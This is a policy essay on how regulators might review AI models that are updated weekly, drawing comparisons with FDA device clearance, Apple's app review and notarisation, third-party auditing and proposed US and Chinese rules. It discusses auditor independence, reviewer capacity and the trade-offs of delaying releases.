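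A 510(k) usually takes four to five months from filing to clearance. If a developer released a new version every week and clearance took 140 days, the cleared version would be 20 versions behind. The FDA's fee for a 510(k) in the 2026 financial year was $26,067, or a quarter of that for a small company, so filing weekly would cost about $1.4 million a year in fees at the full rate. The fee for premarket approval of a high-risk device was $579,272.

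Apple handles about 25,000 submissions a day, while the FDA authorises around ten devices a day. Apple had about 500 reviewers in 2021. The FDA's device centre had roughly 2,000 staff before the job cuts of 2025, although many of them did other work. Apple can keep up because its reviewers spend only minutes on each app. Hiring more people would only partly help a gatekeeper that wanted to review as many submissions as Apple does, as thoroughly as the FDA does.

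Suppose a gatekeeper is responsible for 1,000 AI products, each updated weekly. A full review takes 400 hours of work, a quick check takes one hour, and a reviewer works 1,600 hours a year.

| Policy | Hours a year | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Full review of every update | 20.8 million | 13,000 |
| Quick check of every update | 52,000 | 33 |
| Quick check of every update, and a full review of one in 100 | 260,000 | 163 |

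The last policy is affordable, but each product would get a full review only about once every two years. It works only if the gatekeeper picks the right updates to review, so the rules for sorting changes matter more than the number of reviewers.

### Private gates and their owners' interests

App stores show that a private company can quickly review millions of products before release. But the companies that run these stores also profit from the rules they set, which has led to disputes. The best known is a lawsuit over the game Fortnite.

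Apple took a commission of up to 30% on purchases inside apps and did not let developers use another payment system for digital goods. In August 2020 Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, submitted an update with its own payment system hidden in the code. Apple approved the update, and ten days later Epic turned on the payment system from its servers. Apple removed the game within hours, and Epic then sued.

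In 2021 the judge in Epic's lawsuit against Apple rejected most of Epic's claims, did not find that Apple was an illegal monopolist, and ordered Epic to pay Apple damages for breaking its contract. But she ruled that Apple had broken California law by stopping developers from telling users about other ways to pay, and ordered Apple to let them do so. Apple then allowed links to outside payment pages, but charged a commission of up to 27% on purchases made there and showed users a warning. In April 2025 the judge found that Apple had wilfully disobeyed her order. An appeals court largely agreed that December, though it left open the possibility of Apple charging some commission.

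Epic had deceived the reviewers, and Apple had reason to remove the game. But Apple used the same power to enforce a rule that protected its income. Evidence at the trial also cast doubt on how well the store protected users. An Apple fraud specialist had compared its defences to "bringing a plastic butter knife to a gunfight".

An AI platform owner that also sells its own models has similar reasons to be stricter with its rivals. A regulator could require it to publish rejection rates and waiting times for both its own models and its competitors', or to let another body decide which models to approve.

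The EU has limited the scope of Apple's app review. The Digital Markets Act requires Apple to allow other app stores on iPhones in the EU. Apple complied in March 2024, but every app from those stores must still pass a narrower Apple check called notarisation. Apple scans the app for known malware, and a person checks that it works as described and doesn't endanger users' security or privacy. The check leaves out most of Apple's rules on taste, quality and payment.

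In February 2025, for example, a pornography app became available through an independent store after Apple had notarised it. Apple objected publicly to the app but had no grounds to refuse it under the notarisation rules. But even a narrow check can lead to disputes. In 2024 Apple rejected two apps that it later approved. It refused to notarise UTM SE, which runs old computer systems on a phone, because of guideline 2.5.2, the rule on downloaded code. It also twice rejected Epic's own app store, partly because an "Install" button looked too much like Apple's.

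Notarisation is a good model for one part of the approval process for AI models. A public body could confirm which company made a version, record its hash, check that the required test results were attached, and sign it within minutes. Hospitals could then refuse any unsigned version. The signature would show only that the version was the one on record. Users would need to know that it didn't guarantee safety, since Apple has mistakenly notarised Mac malware.

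### Appeals and pressure from governments

Apple says that in 2025 it restored 423 apps after 26,305 appeals against removal, or about 1.6%, and 499 developer accounts after 10,127 appeals against closure, or about 5%. It says both rates are low because most of these cases involve fraud or, for apps, illegality.

That may well be true, since nearly all the account closures were for fraud. But Apple also decides the appeals, and a gatekeeper that rarely admitted mistakes would produce similar numbers. An outside body could check by reviewing a random sample of the appeals. If it would have restored 10% of the apps, Apple wrongly turned down about 2,200 developers. In the EU, developers can already take some disputes with a platform to a certified outside body, but its decisions aren't binding.

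An AI developer would need a faster appeal than most, because a version will be obsolete if the decision takes six months. One solution is to set a deadline of perhaps ten working days and let the previous approved version stay in use until the appeal is decided.

A central gatekeeper also gives governments a convenient place to apply pressure. Apple removed 2,045 apps in 2025 because governments demanded it, and 1,213 of those demands came from Russia. A gatekeeper for AI would face similar demands about what models may output. Publishing each demand, as Apple does in summary, would at least let outsiders see which governments are applying pressure.

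### Two attempts to trust the developer

If nobody can review every update, the gatekeeper could review the company once and let it release products with fewer checks. The FDA tried this in a pilot called Pre-Cert, which it announced in 2017. It chose nine companies from more than 100 applicants. The nine included Apple, Samsung, Roche and Pear Therapeutics, a start-up that made apps doctors could prescribe.

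The FDA planned to rate each company on patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and how actively it looked for problems. A company with a good rating could release low-risk software without a review and get a shorter review for riskier products. In return, it would share data on how its products performed in use.

The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 and explained in its final report that existing law didn't let it put the scheme into practice. The law required the agency to judge devices, and a company's good rating could not replace the evidence required for each product. Three senators had questioned the legal basis as early as 2018. Participation was voluntary, and the FDA could test the idea on only a few products, which also went through ordinary review. Pear's insomnia app, for example, went through the pilot and a normal 510(k) review at the same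 time.

Congress could fix the legal problem, but the pilot also left open whether well-run companies make safer products. Nine companies with a handful of products between them were too few to settle that. A rating can also go out of date. Pear filed for bankruptcy in April 2023, and a company in that position may lose the people who earned it the rating.

More recently, Harrison.ai, which makes software for reading medical scans, petitioned the FDA to loosen its rules for four types of radiology software: programs that detect abnormalities, help diagnose them, do both, or flag which scans a radiologist should read first. Under its proposal, once the FDA had cleared at least one relevant product from a manufacturer, that manufacturer would no longer need a new 510(k) for certain later capabilities. It would still have to follow the FDA's quality rules and would face stronger expectations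 for monitoring, transparency and training.

The FDA opened the petition for public comment from 29 December 2025 to 27 February 2026. Rad AI's *As Healthcare AI Changes On The Fly*, a post by a company that sells radiology software, supports the general approach but warns that monitoring might get too little money or enforcement and that manufacturers might stretch the definition of a permitted update. The petition covers updates that the manufacturer controls, not software that learns by itself while in use.

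One clearance shows that a company knows how to run a study and keep records, but not that its next program works. A manufacturer with an excellent detector of broken wrists could still make a poor detector of brain haemorrhages. The exemption would be easier to defend if the FDA fully reviewed a random sample of the exempt products and withdrew the exemption from any company whose products failed.

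### Paying someone else to check

Private auditors could supply the staff that an agency lacks. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would have the Commerce Department license "independent verification organisations" to check the largest developers. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that the government can't run the tests itself because adequate tests don't exist yet. The best independent work comes from a few small groups, such as METR, that depend on whatever access they can negotiate. Licensing would give investors and researchers a reason to build a proper auditing industry.

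Supporters also expect competition to keep auditors honest. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that developers will avoid auditors known for being slow, incompetent or expensive, and that the government can revoke the licence of one that does biased or shoddy work. The threat of losing a licence is a good incentive, but letting developers choose their auditors could easily backfire, because they may also avoid those known for being strict.

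An experiment in Gujarat, India, tested this problem directly. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) studied 473 factories over two years. Some factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

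Measuring smoke is much easier than deciding whether a model is safe, so repeat checks would be less conclusive for AI. But the remedies don't depend on what the auditor is measuring, so an AI gatekeeper could also charge developers a fee, choose the auditor itself and repeat a share of the tests. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the July version of the FRONTIER Act takes a milder precaution, a yearly report by Congress's audit office on whether the auditors remain independent of the industry.

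Auditors also need to arrive unannounced. The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone to roughly 300,000 women, although a German notified body regularly inspected its factory. PIP knew when the inspectors were coming and hid the evidence. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010. An AI developer could similarly deceive an auditor that tests only a copy of the model prepared for the visit.

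### The argument over an FDA for AI

The lawyer Andrew Tutt made the best-known early case for a public agency in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). He argued that complex algorithms, like many drugs, work in ways that are hard to predict or explain. It is also hard to prove who caused a particular harm, so victims can't rely on lawsuits. Tutt wanted an agency to sort algorithms by risk, set standards and approve the most dangerous ones before sale.

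Supporters can point to thalidomide, which an American company asked the FDA for permission to sell in 1960. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better evidence of its safety. While the company waited, doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects, which affected about 10,000 children worldwide but very few in the United States. Kelsey didn't know about the birth defects when she first refused, but she could still protect people from them because the company had to show that the drug was safe before selling it.

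In *Safe Before Sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, applied this principle to foundation models. It recommended that developers prove their models safe at approval gates, give regulators and outside researchers access to the models, and pay fees to fund the work. It based these recommendations on the FDA's regulation of high-risk devices, which includes checks that continue after approval.

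The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) is more cautious and doesn't take a position on whether to create a new agency. It finds that the FDA's methods suit finished products with a specific use much better than foundation models, because nobody can list every harm a foundation model might do. For those models, it suggests looking at how financial regulators handle systemic risk. It also argues that regulators should ask AI companies to show that their products work, which AI policy has mostly neglected.

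The institute considers approval before sale potentially the most powerful stage of regulation, because a company will do almost anything to enter the market. The FDA's influence drops sharply once a product is on sale. This is a problem for regulating AI models, because most of their changes come after they go on sale. A gatekeeper could keep some of its influence by making approval expire, so that companies had to reapply regularly to stay in the market.

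Another benefit of the FDA is that it makes companies produce information about their drugs. According to the AI Now Institute, much of what people know about how drugs work exists because of this requirement. An AI regulator that rejected very few models could still be worth having if it made developers run and publish studies they would otherwise have skipped.

Critics worry first about delay. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year fell by more than half after Congress tightened the rules in 1962. Other economists think other causes explain part of the fall. But officials do have a reason to delay approval, because they will probably be blamed for a harmful product they approve, while patients who would have benefited from a delayed one seldom find out. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whose criticism the AI Now Institute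 quotes, call AI licensing a recipe for "technological stagnation".

Whether a review is worth the delay depends on how quickly somebody would notice a bad update without it. Suppose a medical assistant makes 50 serious mistakes a week. Nine updates in ten would reduce this to 30, and the tenth would raise it to 150. A 90-day review that always caught the bad update would also delay the good ones, causing an average of about 230 extra mistakes per update. Without the review, a bad update that monitoring caught after two weeks would cause 200 extra mistakes, an average of only 20 per update, so the review would do more harm than good. But if nobody noticed the bad update for two years, the average would be about 1,040, and the review would prevent far more mistakes than it caused.

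Critics also fear that regulation will protect the largest companies from competition. A compliance cost of $5 million a year would take 0.025% of revenue from a company that earns $20 billion, but half from one that earns $10 million. Exempting small products, or charging fees in proportion to revenue, would help smaller companies. In 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Senate for an agency that would license the most capable models. His company could have afforded a licence more easily than most, although that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

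The last worry is capture, when an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. The FDA depends partly on fees from manufacturers and, according to the AI Now Institute, must regularly account to them for its budget. Developers are also helping to write the rules for AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework OpenAI published in June that would turn existing state laws into a federal one and then override the states. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

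Probably only an agency should have the final power to refuse approval, because it can give its reasons in public and a court can overrule it. It makes more sense for the developer, rather than the agency, to test every update, and for auditors chosen by the agency to repeat some of the tests. The agency's own staff can then concentrate on updates that involve new uses, weaker safeguards or new base models.

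### American proposals in December 2026

US law does not require general-purpose AI models to be approved before release. A presidential order of June 2026 created a voluntary 30-day review window for the models most capable of cyberattacks, but gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). If a model is updated weekly, a 30-day review would finish about four versions behind. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it, so outsiders couldn't check how it handles updates or how firmly the government expects companies to take part.

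In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a separate voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), they have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for technical controls by the end of January. There is no stated deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies can also choose their auditors, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

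Many campaigners want legal duties instead. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups asked for mandatory independent audits and government-set safety standards. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main bills before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, without overriding stronger state laws.

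- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, comes closest to the FDA's system. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would do the testing.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a draft with sponsors from both parties, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, including the companies' own staff. Models would have to meet government standards.
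- **The revised FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, also relies on independent verification organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards.

For a changing model, the most important question is which updates these bills would cover. The July version of the FRONTIER Act required a public report for each "new or substantially modified" frontier model, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). This requirement is close to the one in California's SB 53, and under both it is hard to decide what counts as substantial. Hashim and colleagues' comparison doesn't discuss how the bills treat updates. If MONITOR's approval requirement applied to every new version, its regulator would face the backlog of 13 versions. If it applied only to new base models, most of the changes users experience would need no approval.

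One provision of the SAFE AI Act deals more directly with repeated updates. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, require a company to keep the growth of its models' capabilities within set limits. Such a limit could catch a series of updates that each looked harmless, if the testers can measure capabilities reliably. But most of the act would take effect only after 18 months, during which a model updated weekly would go through 78 versions. The power to halt a model in an emergency would start almost immediately, though.

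Penalties matter too, since fines alone may not stop a very rich company. The July version of the FRONTIER Act capped them at $1 million per violation per day. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so it might decide to pay for a while. The power to block a release is a much stronger deterrent, but it also makes a fair appeal more important. A separate Senate draft would let companies challenge such a decision in federal court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). As of September, the negotiators were still arguing about who should run the tests.

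### Registration in China and pauses by developers

Since August 2023, China has required companies offering generative AI to the public to carry out a security assessment and file with the internet regulator if their service could influence public opinion. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed this process. Another 105 had used a simpler local registration for products that call a model already on file. The regulator therefore does not have to examine the same model again for every product built on it, although a product's own prompt and tools can still cause problems.

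The Chinese technical standard is unusually specific. A company must write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 types of risk, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. The limit on refusing permitted questions is worth copying, because without it a company could pass by making its model refuse nearly everything. Many of the risks are political, however, and the first on the list is content that violates "core socialist values".

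Under the standard, the company should reassess its own model after an important update. So even a government that is quite willing to control AI companies leaves much of the checking of updates to them. That keeps the work manageable, but the company decides which updates are important.

Developers sometimes hold back a release without an order from a regulator. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed its open gpt-oss models by several weeks to run more safety tests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

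A developer can pause faster than any regulator could order it to, and can act on a concern it couldn't yet prove in court. But the developer also decides when to resume. If Anthropic had published the score its filters must reach before the pause ends, outsiders could judge whether the company had solved the problem before resuming.
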